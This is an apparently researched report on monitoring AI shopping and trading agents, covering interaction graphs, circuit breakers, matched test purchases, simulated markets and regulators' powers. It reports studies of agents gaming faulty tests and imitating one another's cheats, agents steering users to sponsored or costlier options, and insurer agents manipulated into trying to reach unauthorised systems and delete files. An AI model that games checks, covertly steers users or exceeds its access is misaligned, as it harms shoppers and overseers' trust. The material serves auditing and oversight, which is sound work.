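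Market totals can't show whether an AI service outage interrupts trading itself or the writing of trading software. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes the two on Ethereum, where both leave public records. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, about a third fewer operators released new trading programs. Programs already in use kept making arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between exchanges, at 99% of the normal rate during outages, so they apparently did not need an AI service while trading.

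Most shopping agents call a language model at every step, so an outage at the model's developer can stop them. A marketplace could therefore use outages to learn which agents share a base model. If 40 apparently unrelated agents stop when one developer's service fails and return when it recovers, they probably depend on that service. This method would miss agents that switch automatically to a backup model and those that run a model on their own hardware.

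### How behaviour spreads between agents

Imitation is easier to study in an experiment, where researchers control what each agent sees. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, such as by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions prohibited cheating and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

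When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nobody marked any work as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

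An agent's contacts mattered a great deal, but the effect of the network's overall shape is less clear. Cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to each other, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. Contact was also not enough by itself to cause cheating, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

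All the agents in these networks ran on the same OpenAI model, so the results reflect both imitation and a shared weakness. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Mixing models within a network might slow the spread, but Vaid did not test this.

The tasks were all in programming. A comparable case in a marketplace would be a sales agent that adds a hidden delivery charge, gets the sale through the site's checks, and leaves a record that other sales agents can read. Testing each agent alone might find almost no hidden charges, just as Vaid found little cheating among agents that worked alone.

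### Interaction graphs

To see this kind of spread, a monitor needs to know which agents can influence which others. An interaction graph represents each agent as a point and each contact as a line labelled with its time and type. A marketplace could build one from logs of messages, sales and pages read.

The monitor could then follow a new behaviour, such as adding hidden charges, through the graph. If the behaviour appears first among agents that dealt with an earlier user of it, and only later elsewhere, imitation is a likely cause. If it appears at the same time in unconnected parts of the graph, a model update or common news is more likely. Similar agents tend to have more contact with each other, so the order in which agents adopt a behaviour is better evidence of imitation than similarity between neighbours.

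The graph also helps to estimate whether a behaviour will keep spreading. Suppose six agents read each agent's record, and each reader has a 20% chance of copying a trick in it. One case then leads to an average of 1.2 new ones, and the trick spreads. If only two agents could read each record, one case would lead to an average of 0.4 new ones, and the trick would die out. In a real network, the trick would spread more slowly than this calculation implies, because neighbours often read the same records.

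Monitoring can cover dependence between agents as well as imitation. In a worked example in *Recursive Governance* (2026), one of 17 agents fails and blocks six others that rely on its output, directly or indirectly, while the remaining ten keep running. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues suggest watching for stable groups of agents that exchange large amounts of information, since a group may be able to do things that none of its members can do alone.

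A graph of only the messages between agents would miss some of the most important links. Thousands of shopping agents may never contact each other but all read the same list of popular products. The monitor should include such lists, review pages and shared memories as points in the graph. It can do this only if the agents' logs show what they read.

### Circuit breakers

Once agents start reacting to one another, people may be too slow to stop them. A circuit breaker is a rule that slows or halts activity automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges have had such rules since the crash of 1987. Currently, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops share trading for 15 minutes.

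A circuit breaker needs a trigger that a computer can check immediately. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes triggers for individual agents in a simulated marketplace, such as breaking the terms of more than 40% of trades in five rounds. Penalties then escalate much as they did in the *Institutional AI* experiment, up to a three-round suspension. A breaker for a whole population could trip when agents order one product at ten times the usual rate. A discount could also trip it, so the marketplace should first subtract the orders it would expect at the current price.

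The scope of a halt should match the suspected cause. If a model update is faulty, a marketplace could pause only the agents that use that version. If a false report about one washing machine is causing the problem, it could pause purchases of that machine. Reid and colleagues describe tiered breakers and transaction delays, which allow a mild response before a full stop. For example, the marketplace could hold unusual orders for ten minutes or ask shoppers to confirm them.

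False halts can be expensive. Suppose a marketplace handles one million agent purchases a day and earns $10 on each. A 30-minute halt interrupts about 21,000 purchases, and if a fifth of them are never completed, the marketplace loses about $42,000. If a cascade would cost $2 million and a halt would prevent it, halting is worthwhile when the chance of a cascade is above about 2%.

False alarms reduce the apparent advantage of halting early. A breaker may check its trigger every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the marketplace would halt by mistake about 1.4 times and lose $60,000 each day. A halt limited to a product that makes up 0.1% of sales would cost about $42 each time, so a marketplace can use much more sensitive triggers for narrow halts than for general ones.

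Before trading restarts, Tomašev and colleagues would have someone establish what kind of anomaly caused the halt. If the cause was imitation, the marketplace should remove the copied example from any record that agents can read, since many of Vaid's agents copied cheats already marked as rejected. If thousands of waiting agents resume at once, their orders could trip the breaker again, so the marketplace should let them back in groups.

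Kohli's simulation offers some support for spreading out agents' actions. Combining different selling thresholds for agents, trades spread over time and a circuit breaker reduced severe market-wide selling by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients. Using a wider range of model providers made almost no difference.

The exchanges' circuit breaker works because all the exchanges halt trading together. Separate online marketplaces have no equivalent. If one marketplace halted a rush for washing machines, the agents could place the same orders on another site within seconds, so the halt would only move the problem. The second site's operators might not know why orders had jumped.

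Some companies can intervene across marketplaces, but each can affect only some agents. An agent provider could pause its own agents everywhere, and a model developer could suspend a faulty version on its own servers. A payment network could delay purchases flagged as coming from agents. None of them could selectively stop an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer and pays with an ordinary card number.

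## Test purchases and simulated markets

Logs and price screens are evidence of what agents did. To find out whether an agent steered a shopper to a worse deal, a monitor also needs to know what the agent would have bought if no seller had paid for a recommendation, or if the shopper had used a different provider.

In the washing-machine sale, the log at least contained offer B, the cheaper and quieter machine that the agent passed over. If the marketplace had never shown B to this agent, its choice would have looked sensible in the log.

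Comparing the sale with other shoppers' purchases helps only if those shoppers received the same offers. If a neighbour paid $615 for the same machine, the reason could be a loyalty discount, a later delivery date, a price change that afternoon or a payment to the first shopper's agent provider. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that detailed and persistent personalisation could make steering less visible to consumers. People could pay more for products that suit them less. The CMA considers steering that harms consumers' economic interests likely to be unlawful, but it does not estimate how often this happens.

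Companies' own tests rarely answer the question either. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) points out that travel sites judge a new assistant by whether more people book. An assistant can raise bookings as much by talking travellers into a worse hotel as by finding them a better one.

### Matched test purchases

In a matched test purchase, an auditor gives two agents the same task at the same time and changes one feature.

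| What differs | What stays the same | What a consistent gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Request, shopper profile, location, time | One provider's agent gets worse deals, for whatever reason |
| Shopper profile | Request, provider, location, time | The agent or the sellers treat some shoppers differently |
| Seller's payment to the provider | Everything else, including the products on sale | Payment changes what the agent recommends |

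To compare two providers, the auditor could open a new account with each and ask both agents for a quiet washing machine for at most £650, delivered by Friday. The auditor would record every offer each agent displayed and the final price including all charges, then repeat the test with other products. In some tests, both accounts should have the same provider and profile, because agents often choose differently when they repeat a task. The differences between these matching accounts show how much variation to expect by chance.

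Price alone is a poor measure when the agents buy different machines, since one that costs £20 more may be worth it. The auditor can specify the exact machine, which tests the price an agent gets but not its choice of product, or decide beforehand how much each decibel of noise reduction is worth. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also cautions against equating the product an AI model selects with the benefit to the user.

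Auditors also need to choose shopper profiles carefully, because some differences in treatment are useful. *PACEShop* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, pairs each of 1,132 shopping queries with four shopper profiles and keeps the available products fixed. A shopper with a tiny kitchen should get a different recommendation from one with a large family. To look for unfair treatment, an auditor would vary something irrelevant to what the shopper needs, such as a history of buying expensive shoes.

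Test accounts also have to look real. Auditors often control them with scripts, but scripted accounts behave too predictably, and human testers are expensive. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes having AI agents run the accounts. This makes the accounts' behaviour more varied, but two agents may browse differently and so receive different offers. Auditors can avoid this by having an agent browse once, then replaying its clicks on both accounts.

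Auditors should test the service that shoppers use, which may differ from the version sold to software developers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers sent 117 shopping queries, three times each, to ChatGPT and Gemini through both their websites and their developer interfaces, and treated the two routes as separate conditions. The researchers used logged-out sessions with no history, which made the answers easier to compare but left untested how the services treat shoppers whose history they have.

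### How many pairs are enough

For an average price gap, the number of pairs an auditor needs is approximately

*n* = (*z*<sub>1−α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>1−β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> × σ<sub>d</sub><sup>2</sup> / δ<sup>2</sup>.

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting, and σ<sub>d</sub> is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. α is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap, and β is the chance of missing a gap of size δ. The *z* values come from the normal distribution.

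Suppose a British authority wants to detect a £2 gap between two providers when the differences have a standard deviation of £10. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, known as 80% power. The *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> / 2<sup>2</sup> = 7.84 × 25 = 196 pairs.

Detecting a £1 gap would take four times as many purchases, or 784 from each provider. Matching the purchases greatly reduces the number needed. If the authority tested a range of appliances whose prices had a standard deviation of £40, and compared the two providers' averages without matching, it would need 6,272 purchases from each provider instead of 196.

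The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If all 196 pairs involved the same washing machine on the same afternoon, the result would be weak evidence about other products or days. An average can also hide large losses to a few shoppers. A £2 average gap might mean that one shopper in 20 pays £40 too much and the other 19 pay nothing extra.

Liu's simulated audit of a travel assistant illustrates the problem of small samples. A language model was told about the site's commissions and then wrote messages recommending trips. A second model, playing the traveller, read each message and separately read a plain description of the same trip. A fixed rule then turned the traveller's impressions into a decision to accept or reject.

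When one model played the traveller, the sales messages produced a net 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs, or 7.7 percentage points. With another model, they produced only five extra acceptances, too few to rule out chance. Liu then ran a further test with 270 pairs. Eight decisions changed, all towards acceptance, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. An auditor should normally fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding more until a result becomes significant increases the risk of a false alarm.

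These percentages probably overstate the effect on ordinary travellers, because Liu chose cases close to the point where the decision would flip. The commission was also not the only difference between the sales messages and the plain descriptions, so sales language in general may explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would give the assistant the same instructions both times and change only which hotel paid more.

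### What sways a shopping agent

Researchers have used controlled comparisons to measure several influences on agents' choices. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on eight types of product, including washing machines. For each type, they generated 500 pages with random product positions and labels, and small random changes to prices and ratings.

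All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page.

People also show position bias. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found more of it among humans than among most AI agents in an experiment with 48 positions in a list. A biased agent may therefore still choose better than its principal would.

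In the mock store, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chance of being chosen by an agent from 10% to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" label from the store raised it to between 20% and 43%.

Agents can react very differently when the company that runs them asks them to favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and co-authors in which a travel assistant's standing instructions mention sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The assistant must choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one for $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged 53%. An audit that only added and removed "Sponsored" labels would not have detected this effect.

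When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the two OpenAI models. But the assistant already had the details of both flights, and asking for a table wouldn't help if the agent had never received the cheaper offer.

Counting choices can also hide how strong an influence is. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave agents two equivalent products, added a sentence to one product's description, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table gives GPT-4o's results for headphones.

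| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price premium that cancels its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| A neutral fact | About 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 in 10 buyers keep it (the rival's description said that 1 in 10 return it) | 72% | 22.3% |

On $130 headphones, the best-seller claim is worth about $17 and the neutral fact less than $3, although the two look equally powerful when prices are equal. The premium for the same claim was only 1.8% with Claude Sonnet, partly because that model reacted more strongly to price. The study used just six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines, so its percentages are rough. A premium is not necessarily a loss for the shopper, since true information about popularity may be helpful.

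Buecheler and colleagues also point out that an average can hide an agent's bias toward whichever product comes first. They alternated the order of the two products, so an agent that always picked the first would choose each product half the time and appear indifferent. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first product in about 97% of trials. Auditors should therefore report results for each position as well as the average.

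### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Experiments on a single choice don't measure how sellers respond. If agents favour some offers for reasons unrelated to price or quality, sellers have an incentive to exploit this. Researchers can study such reactions in a simulated market, where AI agents act as both buyers and sellers.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source environment built mainly at Microsoft. Customers' agents can search, exchange messages with businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. In the larger version, 100 customers deal with 300 invented restaurants or contractors. A customer might want two dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating but not know at first which restaurants have it.

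The researchers score each purchase as its value to the customer minus its price. The value is twice the average price of the requested items if the purchase meets every requirement, and zero otherwise. If the items cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 scores $22 and an unsuitable one at the same price scores −$18.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score when they were given the three best matches, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the list of search results from three businesses to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

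The strongest bias was towards the first offer received. In tests with three offers, agents accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time. The lowest rate was for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, which accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by replying faster than by cutting its price. However, the agents did not learn from earlier sales, so the simulation could not show whether businesses would compete on speed.

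### Who keeps the savings?

In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car-rental market in which sellers could adapt. Language models played all 200 renters and six sellers. The daily rate was around $70, and the contract contained two avoidable charges. Renters could avoid a refuelling fee of up to $15 only by filling the tank themselves. An extra package costing up to $12 was selected by default, but an assistant could cancel it online.

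After eight periods without assistants, the researchers copied each market and gave assistants to half the renters in one copy. In further copies, sellers had to keep their old prices and terms. All copies used the same renters and random events, so differences between them came mainly from the assistants and the sellers' reactions. The researchers ran 30 such markets for another 24 periods and measured the main results over the last eight periods.

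When sellers' behavior was held fixed, assistants that could cancel the package saved their users an average of $13.70 a day. Once sellers adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. About $5.00 of the $8.70 came from lower bills, and the other $3.70 came from completed bookings, because renters without an assistant sometimes didn't finish booking a car and had to pay $120 for taxis.

Sellers responded by raising the daily rate by an average of $4.40 and reducing the fees, which recovered about 55% of their lost fee revenue. This could hurt renters without assistants. In theory, people who pay hidden fees subsidise those who avoid them, and when more people avoid the fees, sellers raise the advertised price for everyone. Before running the markets, Huang and Xiao made a forecast with a simpler simulation that used fixed rules instead of language models.

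| Result with assistants that can cancel | Forecast | Simulated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Saving for renters with an assistant | $5.60 a day | $8.70 a day |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Extra cost to renters without an assistant | $3.60 a day | $0.38 a day |

The $0.38 estimate has a 95% confidence interval from a saving of about $0.60 to a cost of $1.30, so the study found no clear harm to renters without assistants. These renters faced higher daily rates but paid fewer fees. The first ten markets suggested an extra cost of $1.71, just distinguishable from zero, while the next 20 suggested a saving of $0.28. If the researchers had stopped at ten markets, they would have reported a burden that the next 20 did not support.

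The result also depended on which models took part. When the researchers changed only the sellers' model, sellers charged no fees 87% of the time. With a second family of models in every role, renters without assistants saved $4.70 a day. This version and the fixed-rule simulation gave clear but opposite results, although both used the same kind of rental contract.

### From simulated markets to real ones

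Huang and Xiao's simulated renters read a contract's small print on 82.5% of days, whereas field tracking has found that only 0.1% to 1% of real shoppers open a licence agreement. The simulated rate exceeded a limit the researchers had set in advance. They continued under a fallback rule, also set in advance, and restricted their conclusions to customers who read the terms but often fail to act.

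Real renters who never read the terms might gain more from an assistant. Sellers would then have more fee revenue to lose and might raise their rates further. But the failure to finish bookings may be specific to language models. If real renters almost always got a car, the $3.70 saving from completed bookings would mostly disappear.

Results also go out of date when developers change their models. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top. Maier and colleagues measured a 45% rate of sponsored recommendations for GPT-4o, while the original study's figures implied about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies. An auditor should record the date and model version with every result, and repeat a fixed set of test purchases after each update.

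Small errors in a test can change the results as much as a new model can. Maier and colleagues used another AI model to classify the answers and at first limited it to 64 tokens. It used them all on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, whereas the original study implied around 65%. They found the mistake only because they had an earlier result for comparison. None of the experiments in this section tested Muse, the busiest shopping agent on Forter's network.

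Simulations are more useful for comparing market rules than for predicting prices. In Lara and Rothschild's *Guiding the AI disruption to the Good Place*, Rothschild, an economist who worked on Magentic Marketplace, proposes using simulated markets to test auditing rules and introduce malicious agents under controlled conditions. The rental study also suggests that monitoring of real markets should cover sellers' fees, completed purchases and the prices paid by people without assistants, as well as the savings of those who have them.

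### What trials with people add

Trials with real people can show whether they notice steering and whether they regret the result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot based on one of five models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

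| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that ranked them near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. When the chatbot hid its intent, only about 15% of readers noticed any bias, so a regulator that waited for complaints would miss most of this steering. Readers could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these books were no worse on average than the others. The experiment therefore measured how easily a chatbot could redirect people,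 but not how much money they would lose.

Researchers could measure the loss with a trial in a real market. Huang and Xiao cite a trial on an online marketplace in which a tool that displayed full prices eliminated most of the overcharging from hidden fees for its users. But a trial that gives assistants to random individuals can't fully measure the effect on everyone else, because people with and without assistants buy from the same sellers. To measure that effect, researchers would have to assign whole markets, such as cities, to have many assistants or few.

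That requires a large trial. In the 30 simulated rental markets, the extra cost to renters without assistants varied between markets with a standard deviation of roughly $2.50. By the formula above, detecting a $1 cost with 80% power would take 7.84 × 2.5<sup>2</sup> / 1<sup>2</sup> = 49 markets, each run both with and without assistants. Researchers can't run a real city both ways at once, so they would need 98 cities with assistants and 98 without, even if real cities varied no more than the simulated ones.

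### What auditors need from providers

Auditors can compare providers and shopper profiles from outside, but they usually can't see or change the payments behind a recommendation. As Salvi and colleagues note, these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs. Whatever legal powers an auditor has to obtain it, a full audit would need:

- test accounts that the provider neither blocks nor treats differently from ordinary accounts
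- the model version and standing instructions in use during each test
- every offer the agent received, including those it did not display, with the commission on each
- a way to remove or equalise commissions in half of the matched tests while leaving everything else unchanged
- notice of updates, so that the auditor can repeat the tests.

If the provider knows which accounts belong to the auditor, it can give them better offers. The auditor should therefore also run some accounts in secret and check whether they get the same results.

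The CMA's report recommends strong audit logs and disclosure of an agent's incentives and affiliations. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the CMA's separate guidance for businesses tells firms that use agents for price comparison to disclose how much of the market they cover, how they rank results and what links they have with suppliers.

An auditor can test a claim about which retailers an agent searches by arranging for one of them to make a better offer. If the best offer elsewhere on a washing machine is £640, the retailer could list the same model at £600 for a day. The auditor would then know that a better deal existed even if no shopper ever saw it. An agent that repeatedly misses such offers either does not search that retailer properly or ranks its products too low, and the provider's record of offers received would show which.

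## The powers, staff and duties that monitoring requires

An auditor who suspects that a shopping agent ignored a cheaper washing machine needs the agent provider's record of the offers it received. The provider may refuse to supply the record, and an authority that can compel it may have nobody able to analyse it. To get from such records to a result, an authority needs four things:

- Legal power to obtain data. Without it, an authority sees only what firms volunteer.
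- Technical staff and computing. Engineers have to match records from different firms, economists have to estimate competitive prices, and someone has to be able to rerun an agent on stored inputs.
- Authority across sectors and borders. One sale can involve a marketplace, a bank and a model developer in three countries.
- Power to act on a finding, for example by fining a retailer, ordering it to change its pricing agent or pausing sales.

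Few organisations have all four. A statistical agency has skilled staff and can often compel answers, but confidentiality law usually bars it from passing one firm's answers to an investigator. A marketplace can suspend a seller within minutes but can't demand a rival marketplace's records. A competition authority can order three retailers to disclose their costs, yet may have no power over the foreign company whose model sets their prices.

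### How often financial authorities collect data

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members how they monitored AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but fewer than half did so every year and none did so more often. (The FSB also mentions "annual or biannual" reporting, which is consistent only if "biannual" means every two years.)

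Annual data are too slow to track agent commerce. Agent spending on Stripe grew up to 115-fold between 1 September and the Black Friday weekend of 2026. An authority that surveyed firms every August would first see that growth nine months after it happened.

Most of the data came from surveys, and just over half of them were voluntary. Authorities often had to talk to firms again to understand their answers. Over a third of the responding authorities with supervisory powers had AI-related supervisory reporting in place. Authorities described data collection as expensive for themselves and for firms, and had trouble monitoring AI suppliers that financial regulation doesn't cover.

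Most respondents planned to collect more, so practice may have improved since. But finance is probably the best case, because financial authorities already know which firms they supervise.

### Controls inside firms

Firms that deploy agents see each decision first, so much of the monitoring has to happen there. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft issued for consultation in June, describes how financial firms could control their agents. Among other steps, they could:

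- give each agent its own identifier and keep an audit trail of its transactions
- require human approval, or approval by two people, above a set value
- restrict agents' access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment
- test how agents behave with other agents, both before and after deployment
- keep a "kill switch" that stops an agent or hands its work back to people in stages
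- assign monitoring to staff who did not design the system.

These controls mostly limit what a single agent can do. If every purchase over $1,000 needs approval, an agent can't order 50 washing machines at once by mistake. But 10,000 agents could each overpay by $25 on a $640 machine, losing $250,000 in total, without any of the purchases needing approval. A provider with that many agents also needs a limit on their combined behaviour, such as an alert when the average gap between the chosen offer and the best suitable one exceeds $10.

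The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. All 12 practices are voluntary, and small firms or low-risk uses may need lighter controls, according to *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026). In one case study, a large life insurer tested its agents and found that it could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

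The FSB's final guidance is stricter about agents than the draft. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Agents also differ from employees because copies of one agent share its faults.

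### Who reviews the alerts

Software can flag an unusual purchase or price, but someone who knows the business has to decide what it means. Suppose three retailers raise the price of a washing machine by $30 on the same Monday. A data analyst might suspect coordination, while a former appliance buyer might know that the manufacturer's rebate ended on Sunday and would know which invoice to ask for.

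Monitoring can easily produce more alerts than staff can review. If a marketplace handles one million agent purchases a day and its check wrongly flags 1% of them, reviewers face 10,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these take 2,500 hours to review, which requires about 333 full-time reviewers. If the marketplace instead grouped alerts that share a product, seller and base model, and this produced 200 groups a day that took an hour each, about 27 reviewers could do the work. They would also be more likely to notice a common cause.

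An authority has fewer alerts, but each takes longer to investigate. The price screen described earlier flagged 65 of 1,000 markets. If the authority ran the screen monthly and spent four working days on each flagged market, it would need about 14 staff. Adding the second test would cut the flagged markets to 15 and the staff needed to three or four.

Reviewers who see mostly harmless cases may start approving everything. The FSB's draft suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, but a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If an agent makes one bad choice in 1,000, an attentive reviewer will approve 99.9% of its choices. A firm can learn more by secretly adding known bad purchases to the review queue. A reviewer who approves 60 of 200 such purchases is missing 30% of them.

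In its response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an alliance of three financial trade associations, wants regulators to judge human oversight by whether it works, not by whether a review step exists (GFMA, 2026). It argues that for low-risk uses, automated checks may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain. The marketplace figures support this, since nobody could usefully review a million purchases by hand. People still have to choose the checks and examine a sample of the purchases that pass.

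### A route for reporting incidents

An employee who discovers that an agent has been adding hidden delivery charges needs to know whom to tell, inside the firm and outside it. A possible model for financial firms is the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange, which the FSB completed in April 2025 as a common format for reporting operational incidents. GFMA suggests building on it, and asks regulators to harmonise overlapping duties so that firms don't have to report the same fault several times in different forms.

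GFMA also wants shared categories of AI incident. Its examples include model drift (a model's performance changing over time), data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an agent reads). These are all faults in one firm's system. A format for agent markets would also need categories for patterns with no known fault, such as an unexplained price rise or thousands of agents switching to one seller.

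Reporting thresholds can hide the harms that monitoring should find. In the earlier example, ten agent providers each found eight wrong orders in a month when five were normal. If the law required a report only after 20 errors, none of them would report, and nobody would learn that the total was 80. Firms could instead report any serious incident immediately and send a short, regular count of common errors. The count should include zeros so that an authority can tell a month without errors from a missing report.

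Firms will report less if every report can be used as evidence against them. An authority could reduce penalties for a firm that promptly reports an honest mistake, but that wouldn't encourage reports of coordinated pricing, which is profitable for the firms involved. To detect coordinated pricing, the authority would still need its own screens and rewards for people who report it.

### What different countries can observe

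Four UK regulators have responsibilities that bear on AI agents, and they work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026) notes that a single shopping assistant could fall under all four. In the washing-machine sale, their remits divide roughly as follows.

| Regulator | What falls within its remit | What it would probably not see |
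|---|---|---|
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition between sellers; misleading claims; unfair terms | Payment records and agents' logs, until it asks for them |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Credit or other financial services used in the sale | The search and the rejected offers |
| Information Commission (ICO) | How the agent used the shopper's personal data | Whether $640 was a competitive price |
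| Ofcom | Telecoms and online safety | Most of an ordinary appliance sale |

The four agree that existing law already applies to agents. Their paper, which is not a statement of policy, also recognises that a network of agents can cause harm even when each agent looks harmless, and that regulators and firms may need new tools to detect such harm. Regulators are already experimenting with "monitoring agents" that check whether firms comply.

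The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, is a joint statement by British regulators on personal agents and the law. A joint letter from the DRCF (2026) to ministers followed on 16 November, setting out what the regulators expect of companies that launch such agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter as saying that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". The regulators can compel a good deal of information once they investigate, but before a launch they partly depend on companies choosing to talk to them.

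Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, points out that the forum has no power to settle a disagreement between its members. The CMA might want agent providers to keep rejected offers for five years to help it find coordinated prices, while the ICO might consider two years of personal data excessive. If they couldn't agree, companies would have to guess which regulator to satisfy. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. That reflects how agents work, but addressing expectations to a company doesn't give the FCA legal power over it.

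In the European Union, authorities can learn more about an AI system before its launch than about its later effects on a market. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act relies on reporting before market entry. A pricing agent could pass every test when tested alone, then begin matching rivals' prices six months later. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use and report serious incidents, but most shopping and pricing agents are not on the high-risk list. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to property and breaches of fundamental rights law, so a $25 overcharge would not count, even if a million shoppers paid it.

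With the responsible minister's approval, Australia's competition authority can hold a price inquiry and compel companies to supply information. It studied digital platforms this way from 2020 to 2025, reporting every six months. A similar inquiry into AI agents could follow prices and fees through several model updates. But such an inquiry ends on a set date, and the authority generally has to go to court to penalise a company.

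US authorities have strong powers to study a particular practice, which the Federal Trade Commission used in its orders on personalised pricing. For AI developers, however, they have recently relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Meta, which runs Muse, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An audit of Meta's internal controls could improve confidence in how it runs Muse, but would not by itself show what Muse's users paid or how their purchases affected other shoppers.

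### Should agents have their own reporting rules?

Regulators and firms disagree about whether to create reporting duties specifically for agents or rely on technology-neutral rules, which impose the same duties whatever software a firm uses. The authorities that the FSB interviewed preferred to remain technology-neutral unless AI-specific rules became necessary. GFMA also favors technology-neutral rules and opposes a separate regime for AI. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI.

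Technology-neutral rules have the advantage of covering the same harm whatever software causes it. A shopper who overpays by $30 because of a simple price-matching rule loses as much as one who overpays because of an AI agent. In the earlier example of a country where fixed rules set prices in 30% of online sales and AI agents in another 5%, a duty that applied only to agents would miss six-sevenths of automatically priced sales. A retailer could also avoid the duty by having an agent write a fixed rule each morning for ordinary software to apply. And if using agents requires extra reporting, some firms will keep older software even where an agent would serve customers better.

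Rules written for today's agents may also become outdated. GFMA warns that rigid, technology-specific expectations would quickly become obsolete. Its members already face requirements, and even basic definitions, that differ between countries, and each new regime adds costs for a firm that operates in all of them.

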